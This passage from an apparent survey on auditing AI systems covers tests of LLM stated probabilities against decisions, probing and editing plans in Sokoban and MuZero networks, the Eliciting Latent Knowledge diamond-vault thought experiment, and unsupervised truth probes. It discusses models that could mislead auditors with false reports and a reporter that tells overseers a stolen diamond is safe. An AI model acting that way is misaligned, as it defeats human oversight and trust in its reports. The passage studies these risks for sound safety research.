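To judge the bets, Pal and colleagues had to assume that the models were pursuing the goal in the prompt. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test a stated probability without assuming anything specific about the model's goals. They gave models patient descriptions and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a decision in another. The models could diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide.

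One requirement is that the stated probability should contain everything the model knows about the disease that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. The probability looks perfect. But the model diagnosed 40 of these patients and ruled out the disease in the other 60, as follows:

| Decision | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
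|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the disease | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Ruled it out | 60 | 10 | 17% |

The decisions separate the sick from the healthy better than the probability does, so the model used information that it left out of its stated belief. No preferences between outcomes could explain this, because an agent that considered all 100 patients equally likely to be ill would have no reason to diagnose the sick ones more often. The argument requires that these preferences depend only on the decision and the disease. If they could also depend on the patient's details, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model preferred whatever it did.

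The second requirement is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's decisions should shift consistently towards those that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. This is needed because a model that gives random probabilities and makes random decisions would meet the first requirement. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both requirements exactly when its behaviour matches that of some approximately rational agent who believes the stated probability. The agent can make random errors and have any costs of the permitted kind.

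Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of each failure, they trained a program to predict the true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as an input and recorded how much the prediction error fell. The average reduction was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The heart disease task had the largest average reduction, at 16%.

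The models did better on the second requirement. Decisions moved steadily in the right direction in nine combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the requirement. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are useful but imperfect summaries of what those models act on.

Passing both tests would not prove that a model's reported beliefs are genuine. A model could mislead an auditor by reporting a false probability and choosing its actions to match. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe a pass as meaning only that the tests did not disprove the report.

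### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

Smolin and Wilder use a different account of belief, the *interpretationist* one, which they take from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this account, a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them predicts its actions well enough. The system can have any internal structure, and it can be somewhat inconsistent, since people misjudge bets and contradict themselves but still have beliefs.

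As described earlier, Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision is

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the hidden belief

where log-odds means the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants a and b are fitted for each question, and b has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely is the model's decision threshold for that question.

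To compare this threshold with the correct one, Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision in three ways. For example, they told a model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 33.3%, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test, or offered it a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. In each version, the model should say "yes" when the probability is above one in three. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plot, came closest to the correct thresholds. Weaker models' thresholds varied with the wording and were often higher for bets.

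A weak model can therefore have usable beliefs and still make decisions that contradict its stated numbers. Suppose it gives three patients probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and accepts the two-to-one bet only for the last. It should also have accepted the bet at 50%. But its decisions still follow the order of its probabilities, and someone who knows that it accepts bets only above about 70% can predict them. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief that they don't reliably convert into probabilities.

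Testing for disagreement between beliefs and actions takes more care on this account, because the actions are evidence for the beliefs. If a model gives a probability of 30% but bets as if it were 60%, an interpretationist has no reason to assume that the 30% was the real belief and the bet a mistake. They need many other answers about the same case to decide which is inconsistent with the rest. Smolin and Wilder found, though, that the stated probability was usually a good guide. For the best models, it alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the hidden number inferred from many answers.

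### Why the results differ

| | Pal and colleagues | Yamin and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 at two settings, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Task | bets on 366 forecasting questions | diagnoses in four medical tasks | screening, Werewolf and social science, 500 cases each |
| Source of the belief | one stated or calculated probability | one stated probability | inferred from several answers |
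| Assumed goal | the one in the prompt | any costs that depend on the decision and the disease | thresholds fitted to the model's answers |
| Main result | at most 79% of bets on the right side | stated probabilities incomplete, but only slightly for the strongest models | rankings 80 to 95% correct for highly capable models |

The percentages in the last row measure different things. Pal and colleagues counted a bet as wrong if it was on the wrong side of a fixed threshold, the market's probability. Smolin and Wilder's score depends on whether the cases are in the right order, so a model can score well even if its threshold is wrong. The 50% patient in the example would count against a model in the first kind of test but not the second.

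The models also differ. Most of those that Pal and colleagues tested are older or much smaller than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rose with capability. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model in 2025 and handled the coin bets perfectly, so the task probably also contributed to its mismatches on the forecasting questions. The betting prompt added the market's estimate, whereas a patient's profile gives the model the same evidence each time it is asked.

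Random variation between runs may explain much of the rest, because a model that reasons about the same patient twice can reach different probabilities. Suppose its typical estimate is 40% for one patient and 20% for another, but it happens to give 30% for both in the runs where it states a number. In separate runs, it diagnoses the first patient more often, and patients like the first are ill more often. The decisions then contain information about illness that the stated numbers lack, so the model fails Yamin and colleagues' first test even though it acted on its belief in every run.

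Smolin and Wilder's inferred belief averages out some of this variation. They checked whether decisions carried information about the truth beyond what the inferred belief captured, and found that this extra information was below 5% for highly capable models. The check was somewhat easier to pass because the inferred belief was based partly on the decisions being tested.

They also measured the variation directly by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then sampling five probabilities from the end of each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. Decisions and stated probabilities also predicted each other better when they followed the same passage.

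To find out what a logged agent believed at a particular moment, an auditor should restore the agent's full context from the log, including its reasoning up to the action, and ask several copies for a probability, rather than ask a fresh copy of the model without that context. The copies can't affect the original run, and the spread of their answers shows how firm the belief was.

Even then, the answer may include information that the agent had but didn't use. In three of the maze decisions, gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall. When the researchers showed it the same map again and asked about that direction, it correctly said the way was blocked.

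## Extracting a plan from a game-playing network

gpt-oss-20b could at least answer questions about its maze. Many networks that play games or steer machines output only actions, so an auditor can't question them and has no written reasoning to read. If such a network has a belief or a plan, it is somewhere in the activations, which nobody has labelled.

### MuZero's unlabelled state

A chess program usually stores the board as an explicit state variable. AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, uses the rules of the game to calculate the exact position after each move it considers, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An auditor could draw every position in its search. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, matches AlphaZero at these games but does not use the rules in its search. It learns three functions instead:

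- h converts what the program observes, such as a board, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*.
- g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- f takes a hidden state and predicts how good the position is (its *value*) and which moves are promising (the *policy*).

To choose a move, MuZero applies h to the current position and then uses g and f to search through possible sequences of moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that in training, the software takes a stretch of real play, applies g to the same actions for several steps, and compares the predictions with what happened. The hidden states have to predict rewards, values and good actions, and MuZero learns how the game changes only as a by-product, according to *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026). Training doesn't require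 a hidden state to match the true state of the game.

MuZero's hidden state can therefore omit details that never affect the score or the best move, such as the colour of a wall in some games. Two different positions can also have the same hidden state if every sequence of moves leads to the same rewards, values and policies from both.

An auditor could still log part of MuZero's plan, because its search consists of real moves with estimated values. But the log would represent the position after those moves only as the numbers that g produced. The auditor could therefore see which line of play MuZero selected, but could not check whether it had correctly predicted where that line would lead.

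Later studies tried to relate these numbers to the real game. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) used MountainCar, a simple task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The hidden state had only four numbers, few enough to plot. Before training, nearly all of the car's states had almost the same hidden state. Training spread them out, and the true states came to form a curved surface within the four-dimensional space. Very good and very bad states are often next to each other in the true state space, so a network trained to predict value can't simply copy that space's layout.

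The same study plotted two versions of the hidden state for a single run. One came from applying h to each real observation, and the other from applying h once at the start and then g for every later step. An auditor could log the distance between them, since a large gap would mean that MuZero's search relied on positions unlike those the car reached.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) studies a version of MuZero whose training adds a decoder, which reconstructs the observation from the hidden state, and a penalty for gaps between the two versions of the state. An auditor can use the decoder to turn an imagined position back into a picture. However, the additions also change what the network learns, so the pictures can't show what an ordinary MuZero would have stored.

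### A network with no search program

MuZero has a built-in search procedure, so an auditor knows where to look for its plan. The network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 has no such procedure and no separate model of the game. It learned only to choose moves that earn reward, yet it behaves as though it plans ahead.

The game is Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to think many moves ahead.

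Guez and colleagues called their design DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". The version in the main experiments has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and each of these updates is called a *tick*. A square's new numbers depend mostly on the old numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network keeps the numbers from one move to the next. On an 8 × 8 board, the layers hold 3 × 64 × 32 = 6,144 numbers, which a recorder could save without anyone knowing what they meant.

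Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in these numbers. Their network solved 97.3% of puzzles it had not seen before. It solved more of the difficult ones when they made it wait a few steps before its first move, which suggests that it used the time to plan. But good play could also come from a large collection of learned habits, so they wanted evidence from inside the network.

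### Guessing what the plan looks like

To train a probe, researchers first have to decide what it should predict. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network planned square by square, and chose two quantities for each square:

- the direction in which the player will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never"

For example, suppose one row of the board contains the player, an empty square, a box, another empty square and a target. The player moves right three times, pushing the box onto the target.

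| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | player | empty | box | empty | target |
| Player's next step onto it | never | right | right | right | never |
| Next box push off it | never | never | right | right | never |

These labels describe the future, so the researchers could fill them in only after the network had finished the puzzle. They also change as the game goes on. Once the player has stepped onto square 2, that square's label becomes "never" unless the player will come back.

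A probe for one square takes the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. It has 32 weights for each of the five possible answers, or only 160 in total. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different puzzles.

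Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because the player never pushes a box off roughly nine squares in ten, and a probe that always answered "never" would seem excellent. Bush and colleagues used the *F1 score* instead. For the answer "up", say, it combines precision (the share of "up" predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

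The table averages this score over the five answers, using the figures Bush and colleagues give for each. For comparison, they also trained probes on the board instead of the network's activations.

| What the probe sees | Player's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations for the square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Activations for the square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
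| Activations for the square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Contents of the square and its neighbours | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations for the square and its neighbours, layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The activations for one square contain far more information about the square's future than its contents do. The contents are a weak baseline, since nobody could tell from a single empty square whether a box will cross it, but the comparison does show that the network, not the probe, had computed how the square related to the rest of the board. Adding the neighbouring squares improved the board probes much more than the activation probes, so the network apparently stores most of its information about a square at that square.

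Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its next ten moves. They trained probes on all of a layer's activations to predict each of these moves. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes given the board. An auditor who expected a plan to be a sequence of actions, as it is for a BDI agent, would have tried this first and might have concluded that the network had no plan.

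Bush and colleagues say this result falsifies the idea of a stored list. That claim is slightly too strong, because their probes could detect only information that a weighted sum can extract, and the network might encode a list in a more complicated way.

### How the plan changes before a move

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from tick to tick. Some extended forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow at once.

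The arrows also changed when a path would not work. In one puzzle, the arrows after the first tick showed a short route that took a box down through a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. After a few more ticks, they showed a longer route around the corridor. In other puzzles, two paths initially led to the same target, and one later switched to a free target.

In a set of specially designed puzzles, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target looks good but blocks the corridor. The arrows grew from the far end toward the entrance, and when they reached it, the plan changed to moving the first box out of the way. If the network searches like this, it should need more time for longer corridors, and it did. To solve at least half of the puzzles, it needed no waiting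 steps for corridors 2 squares long, two for 10 squares and three for 14 squares.

An auditor needs a tick number as well as a move number for each decoded plan, because the arrows after the first tick may show a bad route that the network drops before it acts.

### Writing a different plan into the network

To check whether the network used the plan that the probes had decoded, Bush and colleagues changed the plan. They designed puzzles that could be solved by either a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short route, and they tried to make it take the long one.

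Their method reuses the probe's weights. If w is the set of 32 weights for the answer "right", and g is the set of 32 activations at a square, they replaced g with

g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for "right" at that square. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the player or the box had set off along it. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, in 200 puzzles of each type.

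| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, but their results varied across the five sets tested, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. Any disturbance along the short route may sometimes be enough to send the player the other way. The box result for layer 3 is the most convincing because random weights almost never worked there.

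The researchers also improved the network's play. They took 200 corridor puzzles that the network could not solve without waiting and wrote in part of the correct plan. The network then solved many of them without waiting. This result is harder to explain as a mere disturbance, because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce a correct solution.

Layer 2 gave the most accurate arrows for boxes, but in the corridor puzzles, changing only the box's arrow in that layer worked no better than random weights. The same change worked well in layer 3. An auditor who picks a layer by its probe's accuracy may be reading a copy of the plan that has little effect on the next move.

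### Finding the parts that build the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained network of the same design. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of those numbers taken over the whole board, which gives 96 channels in all. They inspected every channel by eye and found that many hold the plan directly, so it can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box will later leave that square to the right.

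They classified 59 channels as *path channels*, which hold the future routes of boxes or the player. Of the other 37, some hold the next move or the positions of targets, and 21 had no meaning they could identify. To test this classification, they stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one move to the next. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

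Taufeeque and colleagues could also explain how the network builds a route. The weights connecting the channels work roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes beside boxes and targets.
2. Each update extends a route by one square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
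4. Where routes in different directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the others.

They checked the third step by changing negative values to positive ones. In one puzzle, the planned route then went straight through a wall. In a larger test, the change prevented the network from erasing part of a route in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant plans, and 48.9% for channels that hold plans for the next few moves. The second figure may be lower partly because negative values have other functions in those channels.

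This kind of explanation is called a *circuit*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that describing activations one at a time leaves out how the network combines them to produce behaviour. An auditor can use a circuit to find out why a route disappeared from the plan when a probe has shown only that it did.

The circuit analysis also showed that the network favours whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes usually connect sooner, so the network usually takes the shorter of two routes, and an auditor might wrongly infer that it values short routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two half-built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target, it chose the longer one.

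The explanation is incomplete. The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain when it switches. Moving the player by one square can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason. A log of the path channels would show where the boxes should go, but it would not reliably show in what order.

Researchers have done less work on this since. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that newly trained Sokoban networks did best with four layers if they had a memory between moves, and with eight if they didn't. That fits the idea that a network can continue an earlier plan instead of starting again, but the comparison is based on how well the networks played, not on plans decoded from them.

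### Why a good probe can still mislead

A probe can detect only what its designers chose to look for. Bush and colleagues' probes give only the direction of the next push for each square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the decoded plan includes only the first push. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network also stores the later push, in separate channels for long-term plans. Researchers also can't design a probe for a concept that people don't have.

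*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in the 1990s, Giles and colleagues sorted a network's internal activity into distinct states and recorded which input led from one to the next. An auditor could log such states without first guessing what they meant, but would have to interpret them afterwards. Sokoban has so many positions that the list of states could be unmanageable.

A probe with enough weights may memorise its training examples instead of reading something the network computed. Researchers can check for this with a *control task*, in which they train the probe on the same activations with arbitrary labels. A high score on those labels would cast doubt on the real result. Bush and colleagues' smallest probes are unlikely to have this problem, because they have only 160 weights and their training data covers more than 100,000 moves.

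A control task doesn't show whether the network uses the information, though. Changing the activations is a better test, but it can also leave doubts. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the network choose a different next move at 10,000 points in ordinary games, sometimes by changing the channels they had identified and sometimes by using probes from earlier work.

| What they changed | Share of attempts that worked |
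|---|---|
| Channels for the next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Player probe | 20.7% |

They conclude that the probes gave weight both to channels that hold the plan and to channels that merely vary with it. The latter help a probe predict the future, but changing them has no effect. This made little difference for boxes. For the player's path, the probe missed most of the effect that changing the channels could have. Even changing the channels directly worked only about half the time, because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

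These figures are consistent with the 98.8% success rate that Bush and colleagues got for the player's route. They changed several squares, repeated the change throughout the game, and used puzzles with a second good route available. Success under those conditions shows that the network responds to the probe's weights, but not that the probe has found exactly what the network uses.

The training labels cause a different problem for an audit because they are based on the network's later actions, not its plans. Suppose a fault turned every planned push to the left into a push to the right. Those pushes would all be labeled "right", so the probe would learn to output "right" for activations that encoded a plan to push left. The log would then show the plan and the action in agreement, and the auditor would miss the fault. Path channels are less prone to this error because Taufeeque and colleagues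 could also trace the weights from the board to the plan and from the plan to the move.

Much of this work still depends on people's judgement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field largely qualitative and notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of what counts as a description of a mechanism. Sokoban was also an easy case, because each square of the board has its own place in the network. Most networks are not laid out this way, and the probes for gpt-oss-20b's position in its maze were much less accurate.

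### Keeping a running log of decoded plans

Running the probes would take very little compute. Decoding both quantities for all 64 squares takes about 20,000 multiplications per layer and produces 128 labels per move. The recorder should also save the activations, so that an auditor can later apply a better probe or look for something nobody had thought of. At four bytes per number, saving all 6,144 activations would take about 25 kilobytes per move, or 3 megabytes for a 120-move game.

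Each entry should include the scores for all five answers, not just the arrow that scored highest. The auditor also needs the probe's error rates. In layer 3, about one in seven arrows for pushing a box up was wrong, meaning the push never happened. Some of these arrows may have correctly shown plans that the network later dropped. A single mismatch between an arrow and a move is therefore weak evidence that the network departed from its plan, but a sudden rise in mismatches would be worth investigating.

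The best place to read the plan depends on the network. In a version of DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, Bush and colleagues could reliably decode box pushes only from layers 6 to 8. In their 24-block network with no memory between moves, the probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block and those for the player's steps up to about the sixteenth, then both got worse. Whoever sets up a log therefore has to find the best place again for each design.

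Retraining makes the log less reliable, because it can change both the activations and the behaviour that the labels describe. For this reason, Bush and colleagues trained new probes each time they examined their network, which was after every million moves of its early training, so they didn't measure how long an old probe stays accurate. A developer should test this after every update, which is easy to do by running the old probe on the updated network.

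Networks trained from scratch seem to represent plans in similar ways. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more networks, each with 21 to 28 channels for boxes and 6 to 8 for the player. But the channel that does a given job can differ between networks, so each network needs its own labels. They wrote a program to assign labels by how well each channel predicted later moves. On the network they had labelled by hand, it found the channels for boxes and the player with an F1 score of only 0.74, so someone would still have to check the labels.

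Bush and colleagues also tested the network on unfamiliar positions. In puzzles with five or six boxes, the arrows still connected boxes to targets. When a wall was added mid-game, the arrows changed to go around it, but when one was removed to open a shorter route, they sometimes stayed the same. With the player removed from the board, the network still formed a plan, though in some cases the plan later vanished. These are individual examples without error rates, and a board without a player has no moves to compare with the arrows.

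Larger boards gave a clearer result. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer wall. It could solve a winding puzzle on boards of up to 15 × 15 but failed on anything bigger. It failed on another large board because the planned route in its path channels faded out after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved the winding puzzle on boards of up to 25 × 25. In this case, the decoded plan was still informative on boards larger than those the network had trained on, and an auditor who saw the route fade could have predicted the failure.

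In Sokoban, the recorder can also check the probes by comparing the arrows with what happened. An operator would then know whether the probes had worked in a new kind of puzzle, but only after each game was over.

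## Finding out what a model knows but does not report

Researchers could label the training data for the Sokoban probes because they could watch what the network did next. In other cases, people may never learn the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a guarded diamond to show why this would make it hard to train a system to report what it knows. The paper uses *latent knowledge* to mean facts that a model relies on internally but that its normal output doesn't reveal.

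### The vault and the tampered camera

The diamond lies in a vault full of sensors and machinery, which an AI system controls. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera's current picture and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. They judge the video because the actions are often too complicated to follow.

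Suppose one sequence traps a thief at the door, while another ends with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve of both. The obvious safeguard is to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues explain why the answer may be wrong:

1. The predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. To do so, it must have worked out that someone will tamper with the camera, so its activations contain that information.
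2. Developers can train a *reporter*, a second output that reads these activations and answers questions in words.
3. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, such as ordinary days and clumsy thefts.
4. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these questions correctly. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.
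5. Training depends only on the answers, so it cannot tell the two apart. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistakes.
6. When the system finds a way of tampering that people can't detect, the two reporters disagree, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
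|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | in the vault | in the vault |
| Thief takes it in full view | yes | gone | gone |
| Thief covers the camera clumsily | yes | gone | gone |
| Thief fakes the picture perfectly | no | gone | in the vault |

This argument shows only that the training could fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy cases would produce a direct translator, because the predictor has already done the difficult computation. But they wanted a method that would work however the network turned out, so they rejected any method for which they found even one believable counterexample.

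For a real network, the first step is uncertain. The predictor might have learned only that certain actions freeze the picture, without tracking the diamond. It would then have no knowledge of the theft to report. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but one informal sign they give is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the diamond and improves the model's performance by doing so. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly require that a model use its beliefs.

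### Staging the thefts

One remedy is to create cases where someone knows the truth but the observers do not. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then writes the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will wrongly answer "in the vault" and be penalised, so training now favours the direct translator.

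The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It gives the right answer whenever people could have thought of the operator's trick, which is true throughout the training data. It fails when the system finds an attack that depends on something no person knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

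Staged thefts would still make a reporter more trustworthy. They would rule out the simplest human simulator, and today's systems may rarely find attacks that humans can't understand. The remaining risk is greatest for the systems whose reports would be most useful, those that know more than their auditors.

### Concepts that may not match

A direct translator also has to match the predictor's concepts with ours. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. The predictor might instead store what is at each point in space. A program can easily translate between the two by finding the point where the diamond is and checking which of the three places contains it.

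Other differences could be much harder to handle. The predictor might use quantities that are neither more detailed nor more general than human concepts and that can't be described briefly. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a predictor's quantities to human concepts *ontology identification*. People could try to learn the predictor's own way of modelling the world, but if it had no entry for "diamond", they might predict every video perfectly and still not know how to answer the question. Uber's investigators didn't have this problem, because the company's engineers had chosen the label "bicycle" and written the code that used it.

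Christiano and colleagues also found counterexamples to proposals that penalise complicated or slow reporters. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### A small process with a known answer

Beliefs are easier to find when researchers can calculate what they should be. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made this possible by generating the training data themselves. They used a *hidden Markov process*, which moves at random between states that an observer can't see and outputs a letter at each step.

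Their main process has three states, and each state favours one of the letters A, B and C. At every step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. The resulting state outputs its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can update a belief about the state:

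new belief in state j = [sum over i of (old belief in i) × P(move from i to j and output the letter)] / P(letter)

This is a Bayes filter like the door robot's, with letters in place of sensor readings. It gives these beliefs:

| Letters so far | State that favours A | State that favours B | State that favours C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
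| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Each new letter moves the point according to that letter's fixed rule. Applying these rules repeatedly produces a *fractal*, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues then trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter. It never saw the states or the probabilities. It had four layers, and each layer held 64 numbers for each letter of the input. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input and fitted one formula to all of them:

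belief ≈ W × activations + c

Here W is a table of weights and c is a list of three constants. The fitted points formed the same fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02. A weighted sum could hardly have reproduced such an intricate pattern if the network had not computed the belief. The result also held for inputs left out of the fit, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

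### More than the next letter

In that process, different beliefs also lead to different predictions for the next letter, so the network might have stored only its predictions. In a simpler process, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Suppose a source repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer joins at an unknown point. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer thinks the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the observer gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. But in the first case the observer is certain that the bit after that will be 0, while in the second the observer gives it a 75% chance of being 1.

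Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that its next output would not reveal.

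In this experiment, the researchers recovered the full belief only after joining the activations from all the layers, so a recorder that saved one layer would have lost part of it. They did not test whether changing the activations changed the predictions. The network may well update its belief much as a Bayes filter does, but the experiment shows only that the activations contain the belief.

### Why this method does not carry over to language models

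The fit required the correct belief for every input, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text because there is no agreed list of states that the world, or a conversation, can be in. Even for a small process, infinitely many sets of hidden states can produce the same data, although the smallest set is a natural choice. For language, Shai and colleagues expect there to be more states than activations. A language model would then have to compress its belief, and researchers don't know what it would leave out.

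A failed search would not be conclusive either. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly, although no weighted sum of its activations gives the belief. Trained networks may tend to use the simpler arrangement, in which a weighted sum does give the belief, since later work cited in the same paper found the same geometry in recurrent networks. These networks carry their activations from one step to the next.

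An auditor might also decode what a model expects a person to say and mistake it for what the model believes. The best predictor of text has to estimate the state of whatever produces the text, including the writer. If a user is mistaken about a medicine, a model predicting the user's next sentence needs to represent that mistake. An auditor who took it for the model's own belief about the medicine would repeat the human simulator's error, and finding an accurate representation in the activations doesn't rule this out.

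### Searching for truth without labels

In an earlier paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without any correct answers to learn from. They relied on the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. They turned a question such as "Is Paris in France?" into two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe then used the model's activations to estimate the probability that each version was true.

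Call these probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training minimised the following quantity over many questions:

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could get a loss of zero by always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so someone still has to decide which of the probe's outputs means "true".

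The method, called *contrast-consistent search*, avoids training on human judgements, which causes the trouble in the vault. But properties other than truth can also give a low loss. Suppose half the reviews in a set are long and the question is whether each review is positive. A probe could give a probability of 1 to "Yes" for every long review and "No" for every short one, and 0 to the other answers. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident but would depend only on length.

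*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) pursued this criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that contrast-consistent search first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of the text, the final "Yes" or "No", and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, although it may be something else.

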